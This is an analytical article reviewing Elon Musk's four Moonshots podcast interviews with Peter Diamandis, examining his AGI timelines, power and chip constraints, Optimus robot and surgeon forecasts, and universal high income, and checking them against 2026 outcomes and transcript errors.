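# Elon Musk's conversations with Peter Diamandis on the Moonshots podcast: AGI, robots, universal high income and AI safety

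## The four conversations and how to read them

Between January 2024 and March 2026, Elon Musk gave at least four interviews to Peter Diamandis for *Moonshots*, Diamandis's podcast about technology and the future. Musk runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In 2023 he also founded xAI, which makes the Grok AI models and had merged with SpaceX by March 2026. Diamandis trained as a doctor and founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which offers large cash prizes for solving technical problems. He also hosts the Abundance Summit, a yearly meeting named after his word for a future in which technology makes goods and services cheap and plentiful for everyone. Dave Blundin, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Link Ventures, co-hosted the longest of the four interviews.

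In these conversations Musk predicts when AI will become smarter than people, forecasts humanoid robots and what he calls universal high income, and argues that seeking the truth makes AI safe. His companies train large AI models and build the robots, so he knows the business firsthand but also profits if people believe him.

The first conversation took place on X Spaces, the live audio feature of Musk's social network. The second came two months later at the Abundance Summit in Los Angeles. Singularity University's *2024 Abundance Summit* (2024) gives 19 March as the recording date, and the podcast released it six days later as *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)*. For the third, Diamandis and Blundin flew to Giga Texas, Tesla's factory in Austin. Musk joined the fourth by video, appearing on the stage screen at the 2026 summit.

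| Episode | Date | Setting | Length | Hosts | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | January 2024 | X Spaces | Over 26 minutes | Diamandis | Pessimism in the news, solar power and batteries, ageing, population, schools |
| 91 | Recorded 19 March 2024, released 25 March 2024 | Abundance Summit, video call | 32 minutes | Diamandis | AI risk and timelines, Neuralink's brain implants, the Starship rocket |
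| 220 | Recorded 22 December 2025, released 6 January 2026 | Giga Texas, in person | 173 minutes | Diamandis, Blundin | Energy, education, longevity, jobs, universal high income, AGI, robots, space, chips |
| 239 | Recorded 11 March 2026, released 17 March 2026 | Abundance Summit, video call | 24 minutes | Diamandis | AI that improves itself, economic growth, Tesla's Optimus robot, universal high income |

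Episode 220 is three times as long as the two summit talks together, and most of what Musk has told Diamandis about AI and work comes from it. Episode 79 adds little on AI. It has AGI in its title, but *Elon Musk on Abundance, AGI, and The Media in 2024*, a timestamped summary by the firm Ray Data Co, lists no segment on AGI. Clips that Diamandis posted in June 2026 come from the March talk, not a fifth interview.

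### AGI, superintelligence, singularity

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. In March 2024 Musk used it to mean AI that is better than any individual human, according to Ray Data Co's summary of episode 91. Other people set the bar lower, at the level of a typical person or the ability to do most paid work. Musk's definition sounds stricter, but it is ambiguous. It could mean a system that beats the best surgeon at surgery and the best mathematician at mathematics, or one that does better overall than any one person, which is a lower bar because any one person is bad at most things. When Musk told his hosts in December 2025 that AGI would arrive in 2026, neither of them asked which he meant. The definition did come up on the podcast's next episode, Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *The 2026 Timeline* (2026), whose published summary suggests that such debates may be missing the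 point, but anyone checking a dated prediction needs a clear definition.

Superintelligence, or ASI in the transcripts, means AI far beyond human ability. Musk's threshold is AI that exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined, which he expects by about 2030. Nobody in the four conversations proposes a unit for measuring that combined intelligence. Musk comes closest in March 2026, when he says that skill at prediction is arguably the best measure of intelligence, while describing Grok as the best model at predicting things.

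The singularity is a period of AI-driven change so fast that nobody can predict what follows. The word comes from the physics of black holes. Musk likes the comparison and says he does not know what happens past the event horizon, the boundary beyond which light cannot escape. He also says, "We're in the singularity." Taken literally, the two statements together would undercut every forecast he goes on to make. Diamandis touched on this problem in March 2026, when he asked how many years ahead Musk could still make reasonable predictions. Musk answered that AI advances in a series of S-curves, in which each breakthrough starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens until the next one. Diamandis asked again, and Musk forecast the size of the economy in ten years. He called that forecast fairly comfortable but never said how far ahead he could predict.

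### Friends with something to sell

Diamandis has known Musk for 26 years, and Musk funded one of his prizes, a $100 million competition to remove carbon from the air. The two agree on most things and say so often. In both 2026 episodes, Musk credits Diamandis with making him more hopeful. He describes hope as a decision, telling his hosts that it is "better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right" because life is more pleasant that way. That is a reasonable way to live but a poor rule for making forecasts, which matters when Musk's tone is more optimistic than his reasons justify. Even so, when asked how the world might reach universal high income instead of social unrest, he predicted both the income and the unrest.

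The speakers' commercial interests are easy to see. When Diamandis asks in episode 220 whether the batteries that could double the yearly output of the American grid are in development, Musk answers that Tesla makes them. By March 2026 SpaceX had filed for a share offering and entered its quiet period, when securities rules limit what a company may say in public, so Musk declined to give dates for its orbiting data centers. Diamandis co-founded Fountain Life, a company that sells detailed body scans and genetic tests, and it comes up in all four conversations, twice as a direct invitation to Musk. Musk replied the first time that he had shown an MRI scan to his doctors and to Grok, and that none of them had found anything. *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (Friend, 2025), a *New Yorker* article on the longevity business, opens with Diamandis and likens him to a genie emerging from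 a lamp. Blundin invests in AI start-ups through Link Ventures and through XPV, the fund he runs with Diamandis.

Everyone involved jokes about this. Early in episode 220, Musk photographed Diamandis and asked Grok to roast him, and Grok described a man smiling as if he had found "a new way to monetize hope". The phrase comes up again throughout the interview, and Diamandis opened the March talk with it.

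The statements that deserve the most trust are those that go against Musk's interests, such as his admission in March 2026 that Grok was behind its competitors on coding. The best example came when Diamandis pressed him hardest, on universal high income, Musk's forecast that everyone will be able to have whatever goods and services they want. Diamandis asked how it would work, and Musk described robots doing whatever people ask. Diamandis asked again, and Musk called it a good question. The third time, Diamandis ruled out taxing and redistributing and told Musk to reason it through with him. Musk said he was open to ideas: "it's not like I got this all figured out". But Diamandis then offered his own answer, that people would get cheap goods and services instead of a cheque, and Musk's best guess, falling prices, was similar. It is hard to tell from the exchange how much of the theory is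 Musk's.

Blundin's longest disagreement with Musk concerns computer chips. Musk predicts that factories will soon make AI chips faster than anyone can find the electricity to run them. Blundin finds this inconceivable. He argues that the chips are so valuable that their owners would spread them around the world to answer users' questions if no single site had enough power to train a model on them. Musk partly conceded, saying he meant only that power would limit the pace and that he might be wrong. On the big AI forecasts, though, Blundin expects faster progress than Musk does. When Musk said that AI would exceed all human intelligence combined by 2030, Blundin called this "way pessimistic".

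Nobody challenged Musk's boldest near-term claim in episode 220. Diamandis asked when Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would be a better surgeon than the best human surgeons. "Three years," Musk said, adding that by then there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth. Diamandis, a doctor, did not ask what operations Optimus had performed or how a hospital would test it. He supported the claim by arguing that robots with a shared memory would all learn from every operation. Blundin asked where the robots would start work and who would get the first ones. When Musk began to allow for a fourth year, Diamandis cut in, "If it's four or five years, who cares?" The difference matters a great deal to listeners trying to learn how far to trust Musk's dates, even if it might not matter to a patient. Fortune (2026) reported the claim as a three-year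 deadline for the medical profession.

Two regular co-hosts who were absent that day, Salim Ismail and Alex Wissner-Gross, sent questions. Wissner-Gross, a physicist and the head of the company Reified, asked whether Musk had seen *Age of Disclosure*, a documentary about American officials' announcements on alien spacecraft. He also asked when humanity would build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of satellites that would capture much of the Sun's energy. Ismail, the founding director of Singularity University, asked which non-physical constraints, such as bureaucracy or culture, were now the real bottleneck for AI, energy and space. Musk named a physical constraint, electricity generation, and nobody in the room remarked on this.

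None of this is unusual for a podcast, and Diamandis does not pretend to be a neutral interviewer. He opened episode 220 by saying that he wanted to give listeners a dose of optimism. The 2024 programme of his summit also included Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology on why caution is critical, but they spoke in a separate session from Musk.

### What the transcripts get wrong

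The Singju Post (2026) published a full transcript of episode 220. It is good enough to follow any argument, but it contains errors, so quotations from it need checking. For example, Musk's claim about how much more capable AI models could become for their file size appears as "tours of magnitude". He must have said two orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred, because Blundin repeats the number and Musk confirms it. The transcript also gives the novelist Arthur C. Clarke's name as "Odyssey Clark".

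Mistakes about who is speaking do more harm because they are harder to spot. Near the end, Musk talks with Grok's voice mode, and the transcript prints Grok's replies under Diamandis's name, including a remark about tingling circuits. Elsewhere, the transcript splits one sentence between two speakers. Diamandis's line ends at "everyone", and Musk's begins with the promise of medical care better than the president's. Fortune attributed the whole sentence to Musk, which is probably right.

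Retellings add their own errors. In the transcript, Diamandis says he is concerned about the next three to seven years, not the long run. Musk agrees that the transition will be bumpy but names no period. A blog post of June 2026, *Elon Musk (Moonshots)*, attributed Diamandis's worry to Musk. The summary attached to another listing of the episode, *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline, US vs China, Job Markets* (2026), said Musk predicted massive disruption to white-collar work within those years. Punctuation can also change the meaning. In the transcript, Musk advises people not to worry about squirreling money away for retirement, then says in a new sentence that in 10 or 20 years it won't matter. Fortune (2026) instead ended the first sentence after "10 or 20 years", which turned his prediction of when savings will stop mattering to anyone into advice for people who will retire then.

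The podcast released episode 220 in January 2026, but Musk was speaking in December 2025. His many uses of "next year" therefore refer to 2026, not 2027 as the release date would suggest.

Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026) is an English machine transcript of episode 239 that labels the speakers only as A and B. It contains errors. In it, Musk wakes up to a "passive" AI breakthrough, where he presumably said "massive", and says that half of the Sun's energy hits the Earth. In December he had given the correct figure, half a billionth. The summary above the transcript is less reliable. According to it, Musk predicted that AI would improve itself without human help by the end of 2024, more than a year before the talk took place. He actually said that this might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen no later than 2027. Ray Data Co's summaries of the two 2024 episodes are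 a fair guide to what Musk argued and in what order, but they paraphrase him.

### The appointment for 22 December 2026

Diamandis announced at the start of episode 220 that Musk had agreed to a long conversation once a year. At the end, they decided to use the next conversation to review what they had said. Blundin named 22 December 2026 as the date and promised to return to the same place.

They drew up no list of predictions and no rules for scoring them. The interview itself provides plenty of candidates, since Musk attached dates in 2026 to much more than AGI:

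- xAI's Colossus 2 computing cluster in Memphis would draw one gigawatt by the middle of January and one and a half by about April.
- Cortex 2, a half-gigawatt cluster at Giga Texas, would be running by the middle of the year.
- Grok 5 would appear in the first quarter, and might come close to a perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test made of very hard expert questions.
- AI would be giving engineers meaningful help with rocket design by the end of the year.
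- Starship would refuel in orbit towards the end of the year.

Readers can check the first two forecasts against measurements of electricity use. The AGI forecast is harder to check because it depends on a definition that nobody fixed in advance. When Diamandis asked again for a timeline in the March talk, Musk talked about AI improving itself but gave no date for AGI.

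## When Musk expects AGI and superintelligence, and why

On the podcast, Musk has pushed back his date for AGI by a year but kept his date for superintelligence. In March 2024 he expected AGI by the end of 2025 and AI that surpasses all humans combined by 2029 or 2030. In December 2025 he expected AGI in 2026 and still expected AI to surpass all humans combined by 2030. Ray Data Co's summary of the first talk, *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)*, gives the end of 2025 as his 50th percentile, meaning he thought AGI was as likely as not by then, though his own words may have been less precise.

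Musk has made the same forecasts to other audiences. The table adds remarks from reports by Entrepreneur (2024), Fortune (2024) and New Atlas (2024), and from *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of his interview with *The Economist*.

| Date | Occasion | Smarter than any one person | Smarter than all humans combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Public remarks | No date | "Superintelligence" in five to six years (2028 or 2029) |
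| March 2024 | *Moonshots* episode 91 | End of 2025, even odds | 2029 or 2030 |
| April 2024 | Interview with Nicolai Tangen | About the end of 2025 | Within five years (2029) |
| October 2024 | Riyadh conference, with Diamandis | Possibly within one or two years | 2028 or 2029 |
| December 2025 | *Moonshots* episode 220 | 2026 | By 2030 |
| March 2026 | *Moonshots* episode 239 | No date | No date |
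| July 2026 | *The Economist* | No date | In roughly five years (2031) |

Measured by the time remaining, Musk's superintelligence forecast looks less steady. He put superintelligence five or six years away in 2023, five in April 2024 and roughly five in July 2026, so the wait hardly changed in three years. His AGI date slipped by 12 months over a 21-month period, so by his forecasts AGI was at least getting nearer.

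When Musk gave the 2026 date in episode 220, he added, "I've said that for a while actually." His original date was still nine days away, and neither host mentioned it. InDaily Queensland's *AI will be ‘smarter than the smartest human’ within next two years* (2024) partly supports him. It quotes him telling Tangen, the head of Norway's wealth fund, that AGI was "probably next year, within two years". Missing a date given even odds also wouldn't make him a bad forecaster, since good forecasters miss half of those. But Musk gave no odds for 2026, and he said he was confident about 2030.

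Fortune warned in April 2024 that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially when he has a product to sell. In Riyadh, Musk admitted to being "often optimistic on timing" but complained that the press ignores the times he is early. He said Tesla's Shanghai factory took 11 months instead of a year and a half, and its Nevada factory 18 months instead of two years. This record is weak evidence for his AGI forecasts, because his companies had designed and paid for the factories, while nobody has a design for AGI.

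### Ten times better every year

Musk bases all these dates on a growth rate, which he has applied to different things. In November 2023 he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's capability was growing "five or tenfold per year", as Fortune (2023) reported. In March 2024 he said he thought computing power was growing tenfold every six months, or a hundredfold a year. A few weeks later, according to DailyAI, he told Tangen that computing power was growing tenfold every year "if not every 6 to 9 months". In Riyadh he again spoke of AI itself, saying it was getting ten times better a year, a rate he called difficult to quantify.

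At the hundredfold rate, AI computing power would have grown about 3,000-fold between March 2024 and December 2025. Nobody in episode 220 spoke of growth on that scale. Blundin supposed that the industry might make 20 million AI chips in 2026 and 22 or 25 million in 2027. Musk insisted that output was growing exponentially but gave no rate.

He instead described intelligence density, his term for how much capability a model delivers per gigabyte of its file size. He said that better algorithms could raise it a hundredfold on the same computers, and that almost no one in AI understood how much room was left. He wants people to talk about file size rather than parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, because a parameter can take up 4, 8 or 16 bits. According to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), Musk announced his company's Grok 4.5 as a model with 1.5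 trillion parameters. These would take up 3,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 750 gigabytes at 4 bits. A hundredfold gain in density would fit the 4-bit version's capability into 7.5 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop.

Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits will not by itself produce a hundredfold gain. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves a factor of four, and Musk says most systems already work at 4 bits. Later in the interview he argued that the algorithm for intelligence must be simple because it has to fit into human DNA. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. But it holds the instructions for building a brain that can learn, not what the person later learns, and a model's file has to store both. The DNA argument is therefore a good reason to expect simple learning rules, but only weak support for small files. Listeners mostly have to trust that Musk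 has seen evidence for the hundredfold gain at xAI.

Musk then added the gains from better and bigger computers to those from algorithms and arrived at a tenfold improvement a year "for the foreseeable future". Over four years, that would be a 10,000-fold improvement. If algorithms supplied a hundredfold gain, hardware would have to supply the other hundredfold, or a little over threefold a year. Musk's hundredfold gain from algorithms is finite, however, and would last two years if it had to provide the whole tenfold annual improvement by itself.

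The best outside support for his rate came eleven months later. METR (November 2026), a group that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold a year. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. However, METR's tasks are largely software, and a system that can handle tasks ten times as long is not obviously ten times as intelligent.

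### From one AI to eight billion people

If AGI equals one very able person at the end of 2026 and then improves tenfold a year, it would equal 10,000 people by the end of 2030. At that rate, a single system would take almost ten years, until late 2036, to match all of the world's roughly 8 billion people.

The 2030 forecast could still hold if there are enough copies, since anyone who has one AGI can run it on as many computers as they can afford. To reach 8 billion human equivalents by the end of 2030, the world would need 800,000 copies at the start, each equivalent to one person, and then the same tenfold growth in the total. If each copy needed 25 chips, Blundin's 20 million chips would be just enough to run them. So the forecast is not absurd, but it depends on the number of copies, which Musk left out. Blundin argued for an earlier date because he expected AGI to improve its own algorithms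 by a factor of 1,000 or 10,000 very soon after it arrived.

The sum also assumes that intelligence adds up, and Musk has described the total inconsistently. He spoke to Tangen of "sentient compute" exceeding all humans, which is a measure of processing. In Riyadh, his test was whether AI could do what all humans can do combined, which is a measure of work. He told *The Economist* that there would be nothing AI could not do better than people, "apart from being human perhaps", which is a measure of skill. AI could reach these three thresholds years apart. The world's data centers might do more processing than all human brains before AI can do practical jobs such as repairing a boiler. Or one system might outdo every specialist but run in too few copies to do the world's work. Unless Musk picks one measure, he could say at several different times that his forecast had come true.

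### A hard takeoff made of S-curves

By March 2026 Musk no longer talked about AGI in terms of a date. Diamandis asked whether he expected a hard takeoff once AI could improve itself without people. In a hard takeoff, AI surpasses human ability too fast for anyone to respond. "We're in the hard takeoff," Musk said. According to the Moonshots with Peter Diamandis transcript, he said he goes to sleep after one breakthrough and wakes up to another. These daily breakthroughs may be smaller than they sound, since even tenfold growth a year works out to about 0.6% a day.

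Musk was more careful about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He said that each model already largely builds its successor, with people "gradually getting less and less in the loop". He expected full automation at the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest.

A few minutes later in the same talk, Musk described AI progress as a series of S-curves, which does not fit easily with steady tenfold growth. Such a series can add up to smooth exponential growth, but only if each new curve starts before the last one flattens and multiplies ability by as much as the one before. Past growth does not guarantee that, though automated research might if AI could find the next breakthrough on demand, a connection Musk never made.

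The end of 2026 now looks too early for full automation. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work. If the share kept growing by the same number of points each month, it would reach 100% in early 2028, a little after Musk's latest date. It could easily get there sooner, because a share that goes from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is not growing in a straight line. It could also stall on the last and hardest parts of the work. Musk's 2027 forecast is still plausible, and much more so than it would have seemed in February.

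### Power first, then chips

Musk expects AI to advance quickly, but he also says that electricity and cooling limit its growth. In March 2024 he said there was a shortage of transformers, the equipment that steps voltage down. In The Singju Post's transcript of episode 220, he explains that power plants send out electricity at 100 to 300 kilovolts, which must be reduced to several hundred volts for racks of chips. The chips also need water cooling, and he says one burst pipe can ruin a billion dollars' worth of equipment. He expected electricity generation and cooling to be the limit for at least two years, and chips to be sitting idle for lack of power by the third quarter of 2026.

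He reasons that chip output grows exponentially while the power supply grows slowly and linearly, so chip output must eventually exceed what the power supply can run. If he is right, most of a tenfold yearly gain has to come from getting more intelligence out of each watt, so his timeline depends heavily on the density claim.

xAI's Colossus 2 cluster in Memphis shows how a company can get around the grid. High-voltage lines run right past the building, but connecting to them takes a year. So xAI collected gas turbines of 10 to 50 megawatts each, which means somewhere between 20 and 100 of them for one gigawatt. Training a model makes the demand for power jump about. If the chips all go quiet for a tenth of a second, the turbines cannot react in time, so Tesla's Megapack batteries smooth out the load. The gigawatt that Musk promised for January 2026 was to be for "coherent training", with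 all the chips working together on one model. By that standard, turbines standing in a yard do not count, and neither does the older Colossus 1.

Musk recommends batteries for the country as a whole. He says American power plants can produce 1.1 terawatts at their peak but supply only half a terawatt on average, so storing electricity at night would double yearly output without new plants. That works only if every plant can run at full power around the clock, which solar farms can't do.

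After power, he expects the next obstacle to be a "chip wall" unless Tesla builds its own chip factory. He thinks China will overcome both obstacles. He predicted that it would generate three times as much electricity as the United States in 2026 and would "figure out the chips", though he gave no date for the latter. He said that moving from 3-nanometer to 2-nanometer chips now brings a gain of about 10%, so a country with older factories can make up the difference with more chips. On current trends, he expects China to have far more AI computing power than the rest of the world. This seems at odds with his statement minutes earlier that xAI and Google were the likely rivals for the best AI.

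Musk's solution is to put the computing in orbit, where sunlight is constant. If rockets carried a million tons of satellites into space each year, and each ton supplied 100 kilowatts of computing, that would add 100 gigawatts a year, equal to a fifth of average American electricity use. At 100 tons a flight, this would take 10,000 launches of SpaceX's Starship a year, or one every 53 minutes. Musk estimates that propellant would cost about $1 million a flight, or $10 billion a year, which doesn't include the satellites or chips.

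The figure of 100 kilowatts per ton is open to question because heat can escape in a vacuum only as radiation, so the satellites need large radiators, which add mass. Musk had just named cooling as a limit on Earth, but nobody asked him about cooling in space. When Blundin asked for a very rough timeline, Musk replied that 10,000 flights is a small number by the standards of aircraft. The plan needs a Starship that can fly repeatedly, like an airliner. In March 2024 Musk predicted that this would take one or two years. By December 2025 SpaceX had reused the booster but not yet the whole rocket. Orbital computing may well matter one day, but it seems unlikely to contribute much by 2030.

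### How the 2026 forecasts turned out

Grok 5 did not appear in the first quarter of 2026. In July the company, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5, which Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, described as the first model it trained with Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool. The company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) called it the flagship. Because Grok 5 was delayed, the near-perfect score expected of it on Humanity's Last Exam did not arrive either. Musk thought Grok 5 might even point out mistakes in the exam's questions. He recalled Grok 4 scoring about 52% with the picture questions left out.

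In March he had also promised that Grok would catch up with its competitors on coding by the middle of the year and then pass them. On 28 June he said early tests put Grok 4.5 "close to, perhaps exceeding" Anthropic's Claude Opus. If so, he was nearly on time, but the claim was his own and concerned general performance, not coding specifically, and the model was still in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla.

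Musk's guess that xAI and Google would compete for first place has been wrong so far. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that Anthropic was the leader in AI, another statement against his own interest, although the transcript attributes it to the interviewer. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch later found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about level with it, and neither xAI nor Google was at the top.

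Musk deserves a good deal of credit for his prediction about mathematics. In December 2025 he said, "Math's going to be extremely trivial for AI," which sounded like bravado at the time. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published by Alman and Vassilevska Williams in October 2026, overturned two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain basic problems. Vassilevska Williams explained that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. "Trivial" is still too strong, because P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, remained open in early December 2026.

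Musk's forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 has less than four weeks left. He has a case if his definition is read loosely, as a system better overall than any one person, since nobody alive could match this year's models in both mathematics and programming. The forecast is failing if the definition is read strictly, as a system better than the best human at everything, because a company that had one would have little reason to let it lead only a quarter of its research.

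## Optimus robots and universal high income

Musk thinks AI can change how people earn a living before it beats the best human at everything. In The Singju Post's transcript of episode 220, he expects AI to automate office work first, because that work only changes information and software can already press keys and move a mouse. Automating physical work will require robots. He expects universal high income to follow once machines do both.

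### The last cell in the spreadsheet

In December 2025 Musk said that AI could probably already do half or more of white-collar jobs, including teaching. When Diamandis asked when all of that work would be gone, Musk gave no date. He said that, out of inertia, companies keep paying people to do what AI could do until a competitor that uses more AI forces them to change.

"Computer" used to be a job title, and people, most of them women, filled whole buildings calculating things like bank interest by hand. Musk pointed out that one laptop with a spreadsheet now outperforms several hundred of these workers. A spreadsheet with even a few cells calculated by hand would perform worse than a fully automatic one. He concluded that "companies that are entirely AI will demolish companies that are not".

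The example is good evidence about speed, since one person in the middle of an automated process slows down the rest of it, but it is weaker evidence about jobs. Spreadsheets replaced human calculators, but they also made accountants and financial analysts more useful, and both professions grew. Musk argues that AI could do the new jobs too. Later in the interview he said of AI computing power, "It's not a human productivity amplifier. It's an independent productivity generator." If he is right, the history of accountants is no guide to AI's effect on jobs, because a spreadsheet always needed somebody to decide what to calculate.

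His plans for his own company sound less drastic. In the Moonshots with Peter Diamandis transcript of their March 2026 talk, he says that Tesla employs about 150,000 people, plans no layoffs and will hire more, while output per person gets "nutty high". That can work if sales grow faster than output per person. If every worker produced ten times as much and Tesla kept them all, it would have to sell ten times as much. One company can do this by taking customers from others, whose workers then lose their jobs. A whole economy can do it only by growing tenfold, which Musk forecasts for the next ten years. Under that forecast, mass unemployment would require output per worker to rise by much more than ten times.

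### Three exponentials and a pair of hands

Musk expects Optimus robots to do physical work. He says a humanoid robot's usefulness is the product of the ability of its AI software, the power of its AI chips and its electromechanical dexterity, all of which are growing exponentially. If each doubles every year, usefulness grows eightfold a year and 512-fold in three years. He also expects robots to build more robots, so he calls the whole process a "recursive multiplicable triple exponential".

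Three exponentials multiplied together are one faster exponential, despite the name. Better chips are also part of the reason AI software improves, so multiplying chip gains by software gains counts some progress twice.

Multiplication also lets one weak factor hold back the rest. If dexterity stops improving, eightfold growth drops to fourfold, and if dexterity is close to zero, so is the product. The formula understates this limit, because it lets software that is ten times better make up for a hand that is a tenth as good as it needs to be. In surgery, better software would not make up for that hand, because the robot still has to hold the needle.

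Robots that build robots would increase the number of robots but not their skill. When Blundin asked whether Musk literally meant Optimus building Optimus, he said, "Well, not right now but will be." Diamandis recalled an earlier forecast of 10 billion robots by 2040, and Musk called that a low number. Tesla designed its first large production line, in Fremont, California, for a million robots a year. If a million robots were in use at the end of 2028, the number would have to more than double every year for the next 12 years to reach 10 billion. Average yearly production would be about nine times the world's current output of motor vehicles. Musk granted that manufacturing is very difficult but didn't say what would limit it, and Diamandis suggested metal.

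### What Tesla had built by December 2026

| Musk's forecast | When he made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production of Optimus 3 starts in summer 2026, very slowly | March 2026 | Several hundred robots a week by August |
| High-volume production around summer 2027 | March 2026 | Now expected around the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| New Optimus factory building in Texas might be finished within a year | December 2025 | Under construction |
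| Robots no longer rare in two years (end of 2027) | December 2025 | First deliveries outside Tesla expected around the end of 2027 |
| Better than the best surgeons in three to four years (end of 2028 or 2029) | December 2025 | Hands, durability and AI all still need work |

Musk was right about when production would start. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that output had risen from a few dozen robots a week in the spring to several hundred in August. Managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. But Tesla kept most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. Those working in its factories did specific, programmed tasks in supervised areas, and Tesla did not plan to sell the version it was building. Tesla's quarterly update in October called production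 an "Early Ramp" and gave no target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

The hand was the weak factor. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk told investors in October that fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and that robots can't heal as human skin does. Tesla also had to make sure that the robot would not wear out after a month of use. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that Musk expects the slowest of them to set the pace of production. This account by Musk describes manufacturing much better than his triple exponential does.

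The software is behind too. Diamandis had argued that robots with a shared memory would all learn from each other's work, but they have little to share yet. Optimus has no fleet collecting data as Tesla's cars do on their owners' journeys, so Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Chips look like the strongest of the three factors. Tesla's next chip, AI5, should be about ten times as powerful as the current one and go into mass production in the second quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December.

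At that meeting, Musk said he expected a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Over nine months, the date for high-volume production had slipped by a few months. That is a modest delay for a new kind of machine, but it leaves almost no time for robots to become plentiful by the forecast date. Robots would have to stop being rare in about the same month that the first outside customers received one. Even at the full Fremont rate, a year's output would provide one robot for every 8,000 people. Musk was also inconsistent about the timing in December 2025, when he said within about a minute that robots would not be rare in two years and that going from scarce to plentiful would take five years.

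### The surgeon forecast

Musk claims that within three years there will probably be more Optimus surgeons than human ones. The world has roughly a million specialist surgeons, and Tesla's Fremont factory could make that many robots in a year at full capacity. If Tesla reaches that rate around the end of 2027, it could have a million robots a year later, just inside Musk's deadline. The main problem with his claim is that all of them would have to be excellent surgeons, and Tesla plans to start them on dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs.

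Musk's best evidence is LASIK eye surgery, in which a machine aims the laser. He said nobody would want an ophthalmologist to do it with a hand-held laser, and he is right. But engineers built the LASIK machine for one precisely defined task. Optimus would have to use general-purpose hands on soft tissue that bleeds and differs from patient to patient. LASIK suggests that specialised surgical machines will spread, perhaps quickly, but it doesn't show that a humanoid robot should do the surgery.

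Musk has a personal reason to want better surgeons. In March he said he had needed three neck surgeries because the first two went wrong, so even his wealth had not reliably bought him a good result.

When Diamandis concluded that people should not go to medical school, Musk agreed and called it pointless, except for social reasons. A surgeon's training takes about a decade, so Musk's forecast could be several years late and still come true before today's applicants finish. But if he is wrong and many students take his advice, the doctor shortage he complains about will get worse.

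### What falling prices can and can't do

Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, usually enough for basic needs. Musk promises much more, and his best guess is that most of it will come from falling prices. Prices depend on the ratio of money to goods and services, so they fall if output grows faster than the money supply. He expects governments to try to create money faster but still not keep up with output.

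Economists write the same idea as price = money × velocity ÷ output, where velocity is how many times a year people spend each dollar. If output grows tenfold, the money supply doubles and velocity stays the same, prices fall to 2 ÷ 10, or a fifth of their current level. Someone with $1,000 can then buy what $5,000 buys today, and someone with $100,000 gains a hundred times as much. Lower prices don't help someone with no money, and anyone who lives on wages and loses their job will be in that position once their savings run out.

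Falling prices also increase the real value of debts, because borrowers owe a fixed number of dollars. This matters for Musk's argument that only AI and robots can save the United States from bankruptcy. If prices fell as fast as output rose, the economy would be no bigger in dollars, tax revenue would probably be no bigger either, and the national debt would be just as hard to pay. The economy in the example above doubles in dollar terms only because the government doubled the money supply.

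Diamandis had ruled out taxing and redistributing, but he later asked whether the government would have to tax companies' profits and hand out the money, because "someone needs to be buying it". Musk answered this central question with advice about retirement savings. He had already admitted that he hadn't worked out the plan. When Diamandis urged him to think more about it, he said, "Hopefully the government can just issue people free money."

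That suggestion is better than he made it sound. If output grew tenfold in ten years, or 26% a year, the government could create 26% more money each year without raising prices, as long as money changed hands at the same rate. The American money supply is roughly $22 trillion, so this would be about $5.7 trillion a year, or $17,000 per person. That is more than the $1,000 a month for every adult that Andrew Yang proposed in his 2020 presidential campaign, and it would grow with the economy. With 3% growth, the same method would pay each person about $1,900 a year. As an example of what governments can do, Musk recalled that the Trump administration had just sent members of the military a similar amount, $1,776.

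Even the generous version is redistribution, however. Without the new money, prices would fall, and the people with the most dollars would gain the most. Equal cheques would share that gain among everyone instead. A government that wanted to do this would face an argument about who deserves what, as it does over taxes.

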